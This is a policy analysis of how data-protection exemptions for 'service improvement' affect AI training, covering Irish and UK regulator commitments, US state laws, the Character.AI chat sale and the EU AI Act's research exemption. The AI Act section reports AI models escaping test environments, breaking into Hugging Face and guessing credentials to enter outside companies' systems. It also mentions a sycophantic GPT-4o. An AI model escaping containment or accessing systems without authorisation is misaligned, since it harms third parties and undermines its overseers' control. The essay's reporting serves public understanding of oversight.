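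LinkedIn went through the same process in 2025. The Data Protection Commission's *DPC statement on LinkedIn AI Training* (2025) dates the plan to March and the intended start to early November. In between, LinkedIn reduced the kinds of data it would use and how old that data could be, improved its protection of under-18s, and added filters to keep out sensitive material such as trade union content. The DPC went beyond asking for clearer notices and got LinkedIn to train on less data, which data minimisation is supposed to achieve but seldom does.

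The DPC stresses in its annual report that it has not "approved or found compliant" either company's training. This wording leaves the regulator free to act later, but it also means the companies can train for years without a decision on whether they are allowed to.

### Ten developers in the UK

The UK's regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), started in a similar way in 2024, when it had Meta and LinkedIn pause training on British users' data. According to RPC's *ICO Statement on Generative AI Model Training*, the ICO wanted companies in LinkedIn's position to provide plainer explanations and simpler ways to object, among other things. In *We're influencing change to AI products and services* (2026), the ICO claims credit for stopping processing "until organisations can meet their legal obligations".

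In 2025 the ICO extended the method across the industry. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports that it chose 11 developers of large models, based on the risk that they would break the rules, their share of the British market and their use of riskier training data. On October 8, 2026, the ICO announced that ten of them had changed how they handle personal data or promised to: Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cohere, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Stability AI. It had paused this work with the eleventh, xAI, because it had opened a formal investigation into Grok.

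The published examples are modest. According to Privacy Laws & Business' *ICO makes ten leading AI companies change course*, Anthropic updated its privacy policy for people who don't use its products to explain its separate purposes for processing their data at each stage of building a model. Apple said it would add details of its purposes, safety measures and exclusion filters to its privacy documents, including its legitimate interests assessment. As described, these changes make training easier to understand without removing any data from it.

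Anthropic's change still has some value, because people who never signed up for a chatbot can't find out from its terms of service how a developer uses their words, and a policy that separates the purposes makes it harder to describe every use as "improvement". *Major AI Firms Pledge Data Protection Changes Following ICO Push* (Poireault, 2026) reports that the ICO expects developers to identify a lawful basis, be meaningfully transparent, let people exercise their rights and show that their safeguards materially reduce risk. In *Mind the gap*, Jameson, a lawyer, finds these expectations broadly in line with the European Data Protection Board's, with differences over documentation and sensitive data.

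The ICO also conceded, according to Privacy Laws & Business, that developers' current training methods make it technically hard for them to obey British data protection law, and said it was raising the problem with the government. If the industry's normal methods are hard to reconcile with the law, clearer privacy policies won't fix the problem. The ICO has chosen to wait for better methods, and perhaps a different law, rather than order changes that may not yet be technically possible. It has warned, however, that it will intervene against companies that expose people to avoidable harm.

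### Private messages and AI agents

The most significant commitment so far came on December 4, 2026, and concerned AI agents, which can carry out tasks such as sorting email or booking appointments for people who connect them to their accounts. The Data Protection Commission (DPC) disclosed in its *DPC statement on AI agents, other personalised intelligence tools* (2026) that several companies had planned to train their models on private messages these tools had read. After talks with the DPC, the companies committed not to do so.

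Suppose the person with the headaches never uses a chatbot, but emails a sister about them. The sister connects an agent to her inbox and asks it to summarise the week, so the agent reads the email. Under the original plans, the developer could have trained on that email. An opt-out would not have helped the person who wrote it, because they would have had no terms to read, no setting to change and no reason to suspect anything.

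The DPC said that training on private communications is "a serious intrusion" into the lives of users and non-users and does not comply with the GDPR. Its position was unusually firm, as the Board's opinion generally leaves such questions to a balancing test for each company. This was a press statement, not a decision, so other regulators and courts could disagree, but a company that went ahead with such training could hardly claim it had not been warned.

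Several companies also committed not to train on sensitive data, such as health data, though the DPC's talks on this continue. If the commitment covers ordinary chatbot conversations, it would protect the headache chat better than anything else regulators have obtained. The statement leaves this unclear, because it discusses sensitive data mainly in connection with agents that people link to other apps, and its advice for everyone else is to use their opt-outs.

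The DPC did not name the companies. OpenAI's privacy policy for Europe allows it to use data from connected services to improve its models, but this doesn't show whether OpenAI was one of them. Customers of a company that never had such a plan can't find that out either.

### Orders compared with commitments

| | Orders | Commitments |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | Six days in Brazil, years in most FTC cases | Sometimes before training starts, but about two years for the UK programme |
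| Publicity | The regulator usually publishes the order | The regulator publishes a summary, if anything |
| Names | Always | Ten in the UK, none in Ireland's December statement |
| If the firm breaks it | Penalties for the breach itself | The regulator must usually start a case and prove a breach of data law |
| Outside checks | The terms are public, but proof of deletion goes to the regulator | Notices and forms are visible, but filters and exclusions are not |

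The best argument for negotiation is that it can happen before training. Most orders on training arrive after the model has learned from the data, when the regulator can only choose a remedy that leaves the model alone or one that destroys it. Meta and LinkedIn changed their plans before training, and the companies in the December statement dropped theirs altogether. No order has yet undone a frontier developer's completed training.

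Orders are much easier to enforce than promises made only to a regulator. Facebook's $5 billion settlement was for breaking a 2012 FTC order, and the FTC did not have to prove that the conduct the order prohibited was illegal. X's undertaking is almost as strong as an order, because breaking a promise to a court can be contempt. But if one of the ten developers abandoned its UK commitment, the ICO would have to show that the developer's resulting conduct broke data protection law, which is the question the ICO avoided by negotiating.

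Commitments also depend on the threat of tougher action. X refused the DPC's requests until the DPC went to court, then gave way within hours. The Rome judgment weakens that threat a little for regulators outside Ireland and makes Ireland's unfinished inquiry into Grok more important. Denmark's regulator got further with schools because it issued a binding order with a deadline.

Outsiders can verify very little in either case. Everalbum had to confirm to the FTC under oath that it had destroyed its models, but nobody else could inspect its servers. With commitments, anyone can check whether Meta's objection form works or whether Anthropic rewrote a policy. But people have to rely on the company's report to the regulator to learn whether LinkedIn's filter removes trade union posts, or whether an agent's developer leaves out private email.

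The Data Protection Commission (DPC) required both Meta and LinkedIn to write reports evaluating how well their safeguards worked. Those reports would be the obvious thing to publish, with trade secrets removed. When Meta filed a similar report on a facial recognition tool in August 2025, the DPC shared it with other European regulators but published only a few sentences about it. In May 2025, the DPC expected Meta's report on AI training that October. In its annual report, published in June 2026, the DPC said Meta's report was instead due when Meta completes a training run with European data, and gave no date for that.

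## Do the exemptions weaken other checks on developers?

Exemptions for improving a product weaken some checks on AI developers but not others. In Virginia, a developer may be able to refuse a deletion request by citing its research, but the exemption does not excuse it from assessing risks or describing its training data. The second column of the table assumes that the exemption covers model training, which no court has decided.

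| Check | Effect of the exemption in law | Effect in practice | Documented instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | Removes it in Virginia where research needs the data, but mostly not in California or Europe | Blunts it | Amazon kept children's Alexa recordings partly to improve speech recognition |
| Objection to training | Leaves it intact in Europe, and has little to remove in the US | Blunts it through defaults and exceptions | Rating an answer can override an opt-out in ChatGPT |
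| Risk assessment | Leaves it intact | Lets risky processing go ahead in some states | None |
| Training-data disclosure | Leaves it intact | Little direct effect | None |
| Limits on selling data | Leaves them intact | Gives firms more data to sell | Character.AI, in part |

### Deletion and objection

Suppose the person with the headaches lives in Virginia and asks the company to delete the chat. The company could reply that it still needs the chat for internal research, and if that were true, Virginia's act would let the company keep it. There is no public record of a developer giving this answer, but there might not be one even if it had happened, because a refusal would normally go only to the user, who can't sue.

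In the closest documented case, the FTC's action over Alexa, Amazon gave improving speech recognition as one reason for keeping children's recordings. The FTC could act because the children's privacy law has no general exemption for using data to improve a service. If adults had made the recordings and only Virginia's act had applied, Amazon would have had a reasonable defence.

Repealing the exemption would get the stored chat deleted, but developers would still have no reliable way to make a trained model unlearn it.

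The right to object is different because most Americans never had it. King and colleagues list six rights that California's act gives consumers, and none is a right to refuse the use of their data for training. Consumers can find out what a business has collected, delete it, correct it, opt out of its sale or sharing, limit the use of sensitive information, and receive equal treatment when they use these rights. The settings that let users of American chatbots opt out of training exist mostly because companies chose to offer them, so companies can write the exceptions.

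Europeans have a legal right to object to training that uses legitimate interests as its legal basis, and a firm can't remove that right by calling the training service improvement. But an objection does little once the model has finished training, and users may not realise this. In the survey of 211 chatbot users that Tao and colleagues cite, many had mistaken expectations about what opting out or asking for deletion would do. Someone who thinks deleting their data also removes it from the model has less reason to opt out early.

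### Risk assessments

California's privacy regulator adopted rules on risk assessments in 2025 that took effect on January 1, 2026. Before a business starts certain kinds of processing, it must weigh the risks to consumers' privacy against the benefits. It must also state its purpose specifically, and the rules give "to improve our services" as an example of wording that is too generic. Developers therefore can't rely on the usual phrase from their improvement clauses to justify the use in a risk assessment.

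The rules cover training only for systems that make significant decisions about people, such as who gets a loan or a job, and for face or emotion recognition. A 2024 draft also covered generative models, but the regulator dropped them before adopting the rules. The developer of a general chatbot therefore needs an assessment mainly if it processes sensitive information. The headache chat seems to count as sensitive, unless the developer can show that it doesn't use the chat to infer anything about the person.

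Virginia also requires an assessment before a firm processes sensitive data. Like the duty to publish a privacy notice, this requirement probably still applies despite the research exemption, because writing an assessment doesn't restrict the use of data. Europe's GDPR requires an impact assessment for high-risk processing and makes no exception for improving a service.

There is no documented case of a developer citing an improvement exemption to avoid an assessment. Such a case is unlikely in California so far, because businesses have until the end of 2027 to assess processing that began before 2026, and their first filings are due in April 2028.

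The exemption can still make an assessment less useful. An assessment of the headache chat might conclude that training on diagnoses is risky and that few users have knowingly agreed to it. Elsewhere, that finding would show that the developer lacks the consent it needs. In Virginia, the exemption may have removed the need for consent, so the developer could complete the assessment and keep training on the diagnoses. The attorney general can demand to see the assessment, but users can't.

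### Training-data disclosure

California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data. The summary must state, among other things, whether the data include personal information and whether the developer bought or licensed any of the data. The law exempts a few kinds of system, such as those built solely for security, but it has no exemption for product improvement. A developer that uses a privacy exemption to train on the headache chat must still disclose that its training data include personal information.

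The developer doesn't have to disclose much more than that. King and colleagues expect AB 2013 to have a limited effect because it requires only high-level summaries and is hard to enforce.

The EU's AI Act requires a "sufficiently detailed" public summary, according to Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act Enforcement Starts with AI Lab Security Requests*. Some developers have not published one. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that the European Commission has pressed these developers for more transparency, and quotes Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group, who argues that requests for information are not enough to enforce the act. The missing summaries are a failure of disclosure, but nothing connects them to a data exemption.

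An exemption makes these summaries matter more. If a law requires consent, the developer has to explain the training to each user. An exemption removes that requirement, so a public summary may be the only place where a user could learn of the training, and the summaries published so far are a poor replacement for that explanation.

### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Data that a company keeps can outlast the company. Character.AI let people talk for weeks or months with invented characters, and it stored every exchange on its servers, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats*. The company filed for bankruptcy on October 12, 2026, and announced in its *Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice* (2026) that it wanted to sell or license substantially all of its assets.

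The standard contract for bidders in the Character.ai sale included none of the nine conditions that attorneys general from 39 states and the District of Columbia set for handling user data, Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai sale contract omits 40 attorneys general's user data conditions*. On November 16, Smirks and Pangs signed a $10 million purchase agreement. The company was formed one day before it became the chosen bidder, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The deal depended on a court order allowing users' chats to be moved without asking for their consent again, and the privacy promises made to users would end when the sale closed, Rijo (2026) reports in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*.

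On November 24, 42 attorneys general asked the court to reject the planned sale of Character.AI chats. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* names 41 states, including Virginia and California, and the District of Columbia. According to Bot Mutiny's *Character.AI Chat Sale* (2026), which summarises the California attorney general's announcement, the sale would cover more than 21 million American accounts, over 2.1 million of them registered to minors. The data linked each chat to a user's profile and included the company's risk scores for users it had flagged. Some people had confided in characters that posed as a "therapist" or "physician". The company had told users in its privacy policy that "we do not sell personal information".

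The objection had some effect. *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), published on December 2, names Smirks and Pangs as the winner, with a bid of over $32 million for the platform, including its AI models. User data will move to the buyer, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Disney will pay $20 million for certain legal claims and a licence to some of Character.ai's intellectual property. A Delaware court will consider both deals on December 7 and 8, according to *Character.AI Sold for $32 Million in Bankruptcy Auction* (Faisal, 2026).

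No improvement exemption authorised this sale, and Virginia's doesn't cover selling data. The legal basis is bankruptcy law, which lets a court approve a transfer that the company's privacy policy forbids, after a hearing and a review by a privacy ombudsman. Most state privacy acts also don't count a transfer in bankruptcy as a "sale", so the promise in the policy covered less than it appeared to.

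The exemption's role was to make it lawful to keep so much for so long, but even that is uncertain here. Character.AI's product is built on months-long conversations and needs old messages to work, so the company could have kept most of them without planning to train on them. A firm that held chats only for training would be a clearer example, but no such firm has yet gone through a public bankruptcy.

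Even with the minors' accounts left out, if any of the models in the sale were trained on minors' chats, the buyer gets whatever those models learned from them. The buyer can also write its own improvement clause for roughly 19 million adult accounts in the United States.

### The AI Act's exemption for research before release

Another exemption, which is easy to confuse with the ones for data, drew more attention in 2026. In July, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broke into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. An Anthropic model gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. Soares reports that Google disclosed a similar case in September, in which a Gemini model guessed credentials and entered three companies' systems.

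Euronews reported in *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, and asked whether the AI Act covers models that escape from tests. According to Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), the act's AI Office had found the documents that both companies volunteered insufficient and formally requested more.

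The difficulty is Article 2(8), which exempts "any research, testing or development activity" on AI systems or models before their developer places them on the market or puts them into service. This wording comes from the copy of the act published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, told Euronews that the act "very clearly doesn't apply to the development and testing activity". Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026) quotes him and an unnamed Commission official, who agreed that the Commission would not enforce the act during testing. But the official argued that the act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face.

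The Commission has gone further in public, telling Soares that duties on the most advanced models apply "across the entire lifecycle of the model", from the start of the main pre-training run. The two statements are consistent only if releasing a model triggers the duties, which then apply retroactively to its training. On that reading, the duties don't apply to a developer that never releases its model.

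Companies can get round this by using a model internally long before they release it. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal deployment in the AI Act*, notes that GPT-4 was available inside OpenAI for six months before its release. He argues that Article 2(8) covers only the period before any deployment, internal or external, so it may stop applying once staff start using a system in their work. This could matter for the Hugging Face break-in. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, quotes OpenAI's finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in it.

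Pistillo still treats the question as open. One obstacle is that "putting into service" concerns a developer's own use in the EU, and OpenAI does much of its work in California. The act also excludes real-world testing from the exemption, but legislators wrote that exclusion for planned trials, and it fits an accidental escape awkwardly. Scannell's reading seems stronger for an unreleased model that a company has only tested. The Commission would have an easier case over any model already on sale in the EU.

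The act has a separate exemption, Article 2(6), for systems built and used solely for scientific research. Pistillo suggests that this covers work such as deliberately training a small model to misbehave in order to study it, but not work to improve a product. Article 2(8) has no such limit. *EU AI Act's Research Exemptions Can Break the Publication Norms* (2025) concludes that Article 2(8) seems to protect the internal research of commercial developers, and warns that academics who publish a model with their results may accidentally become subject to the act. A university group that posts a modest model online could therefore have more duties than a company testing a far more capable one in private.

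A data exemption and Article 2(8) remove different duties. A data exemption depends on why a firm uses personal information, and it lifts duties owed to the people that information describes. Article 2(8) lifts duties to assess, test and report on a model, depending on the stage the model has reached. That model may put at risk people whose data the developer never trained on, such as Hugging Face's customers.

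Either exemption can apply without the other. A developer that trains an unreleased model on the headache chat in Europe is outside the AI Act for now but must still comply with the GDPR, because the Act leaves data protection law in force. A developer that trains only on synthetic text needs no data exemption and can still use the AI Act's exemption in Article 2(8).

Developers must publish a training-data summary when they put a model on the market, so a model that stays inside the company may never need one. If a state exemption also removes the need for consent, a developer could train an internal model on users' chats without telling those users individually or listing the chats in a public summary.

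The dispute may soon reach a formal stage, as the Commission could open cases against OpenAI and Anthropic in December 2026 or January 2027, according to Bloomberg reporting cited in *EU Readies First AI Act Cases Against OpenAI and Anthropic* (Faisal, 2026). Reporting duties have gaps too. In *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky*, Bastians and Herbosch (2026) argue that the act required OpenAI to report the Hugging Face break-in but that developers may not have to report future incidents. Soares adds that, according to the Commission, OpenAI failed to file a required report about an earlier escape in May.

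### The defence of the exemptions

Defenders of data exemptions can point to legal conditions such as Virginia's burden of proof, California's test of consumer expectations and South Korea's approval procedure. A firm that ignores these conditions is breaking the law, which critics who describe the exemptions as unlimited often leave out. But a firm has to meet a burden of proof only when someone demands the proof, and no attorney general is publicly known to have asked a developer why it needed its users' chats. This defence also doesn't apply to the federal SECURE Data Act, whose research exception drops Virginia's conditions.

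The safety argument for the exemptions is better. People who want a chatbot to help them hurt someone don't write like testers, so a developer needs real conversations to recognise them. European regulators also expect developers to look at how people use their models. The Commission's Henna Virkkunen, quoted by Constantin, said the AI Office's requests covered "monitoring how models are used", and a company can't do that without examining what people type. A law that required developers to ignore or immediately delete every chat would make misuse harder to catch.

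That argument supports an exemption for security, which Virginia and California already have, more than a general exemption for improvement. Legislators could keep the security exemption and narrow the one for improvement. Training on user data also doesn't always make a model safer. Users' ratings probably contributed to the sycophantic version of GPT-4o in 2025. The models that escaped in 2026 did so during tests, where more user chats would have been little help.

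A third reply is that other laws have filled the gaps, and in some cases they have. Wiretap suits have survived dismissal partly because suppliers reserved the right to learn from calls, and competition law helped to stop Meta's crawling terms. But neither kind of law does much for the person who described headaches to a consumer chatbot, because the company is a party to the conversation and probably isn't dominant in its market.

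Finally, legislators did not design privacy law to supervise how models behave. A developer could honour every deletion request and still release a model that breaks into other companies' computers. Anyone worried about this should ask for outside testing, incident reports and secure test environments, and a narrower data exemption would provide none of these. This is the best of the four replies, and it refutes the claim that training-improvement exemptions caused the failures of the summer of 2026.

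Privacy law still matters for supervising AI developers. Italy's data protection regulator got ChatGPT taken offline there in 2023, when no AI regulator could have done so. The European Commission could not investigate or fine developers under the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models until August 2026, according to Tech Policy Press' *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. Privacy regulators can also demand records of what went into a model. In places without an AI regulator, a broad exemption weakens one of the few authorities that can demand those records.

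### Narrower ways to write the exemption

Legislators can narrow an exemption for improvement in several ways without removing it. Most of these have already appeared in a statute, a proposal or a company's terms, but hardly anyone has measured the results.

| Wording | Cost to developers | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Same service only | No reuse of chats in other products | Atlassian worked this way until August 2026 |
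| De-identified data only | Filtering, and some loss of useful detail | Microsoft removes names and phone numbers from chats before training |
| No sensitive data | Filtering, and perhaps worse answers about health | LinkedIn added filters, but nobody has published the effect on quality |
| Training named separately from improvement | A sentence in the privacy notice, and perhaps another setting | Connecticut has required the sentence since July 2026, with no results yet |
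| Opt-in | Possibly most consumer chats | Anthropic used opt-in until 2025, but there is no published rate |
| Records open to a regulator | Staff time and some exposure of trade secrets | Ireland's regulator receives such reports from Meta and LinkedIn |

Limiting reuse to the same service suits a firm like Atlassian, whose customers each have their own documents and search results, but it works badly for a chatbot. The developer's next general model will run the same chatbot, so the developer could say that training the model improves the same service, even if banks will buy the model too. A statute could prevent this only by barring the developer from selling the model elsewhere or by making it train a separate one. Either would be very expensive for a company that uses one large model in all its products.

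A rule that allows only de-identified data restricts developers less, but its effect depends on how it defines "de-identified". Under Canada's lapsed bill, deleting a name and email address could have been enough. A stricter rule would require that no one could reasonably work out who wrote the chat, and would make the developer test this on a sample. Long personal conversations would often fail the test, so the developer would lose many of the chats that teach a model most about people's problems.

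Excluding sensitive data would help the person with the headaches most directly. A strict ban might forbid the developer's software from reading a diagnosis even to remove it, so the statute would have to allow that. A model that never trains on health questions may also answer them worse, which would hurt the next person with headaches. The developer could reduce the loss in quality by paying clinicians to write examples or by asking for volunteers. Several companies have told Ireland's regulator that they won't train on sensitive data, at least where AI agents read people's accounts, so they evidently find the drawbacks acceptable there.

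Naming training separately in a notice takes little effort. If the law also requires a separate setting, users can allow their data to be used for bug fixes but not for training. These measures only help users who read the notice or find the setting.

Opt-in would change more than any other option, but there is little evidence of how much developers would lose by it. The survey that Tao and colleagues cite suggests that a developer keeps about 93% of users under an opt-out default. That figure includes people who never knew about the setting, so it doesn't show how many would agree if asked. The survey also covered only 211 people, which makes it a poor guide to how a billion would behave.

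Anthropic could have produced a better number in 2025 if its choice screen had not turned training on by default. Developers already use opt-in for business customers, but that doesn't show they could do without consumers' chats, which may have improved the business products too.

Developers could open their records to a regulator without losing any data. A developer would record which chats it used, why it needed them, what it removed and whether the model repeats any of them, and the regulator could ask for that record. California's risk assessments are similar, but they leave out most training of general chatbots. South Korea's published approvals will go further. Reports that only a regulator sees, like those Meta and LinkedIn must file in Ireland, are less useful to the public.
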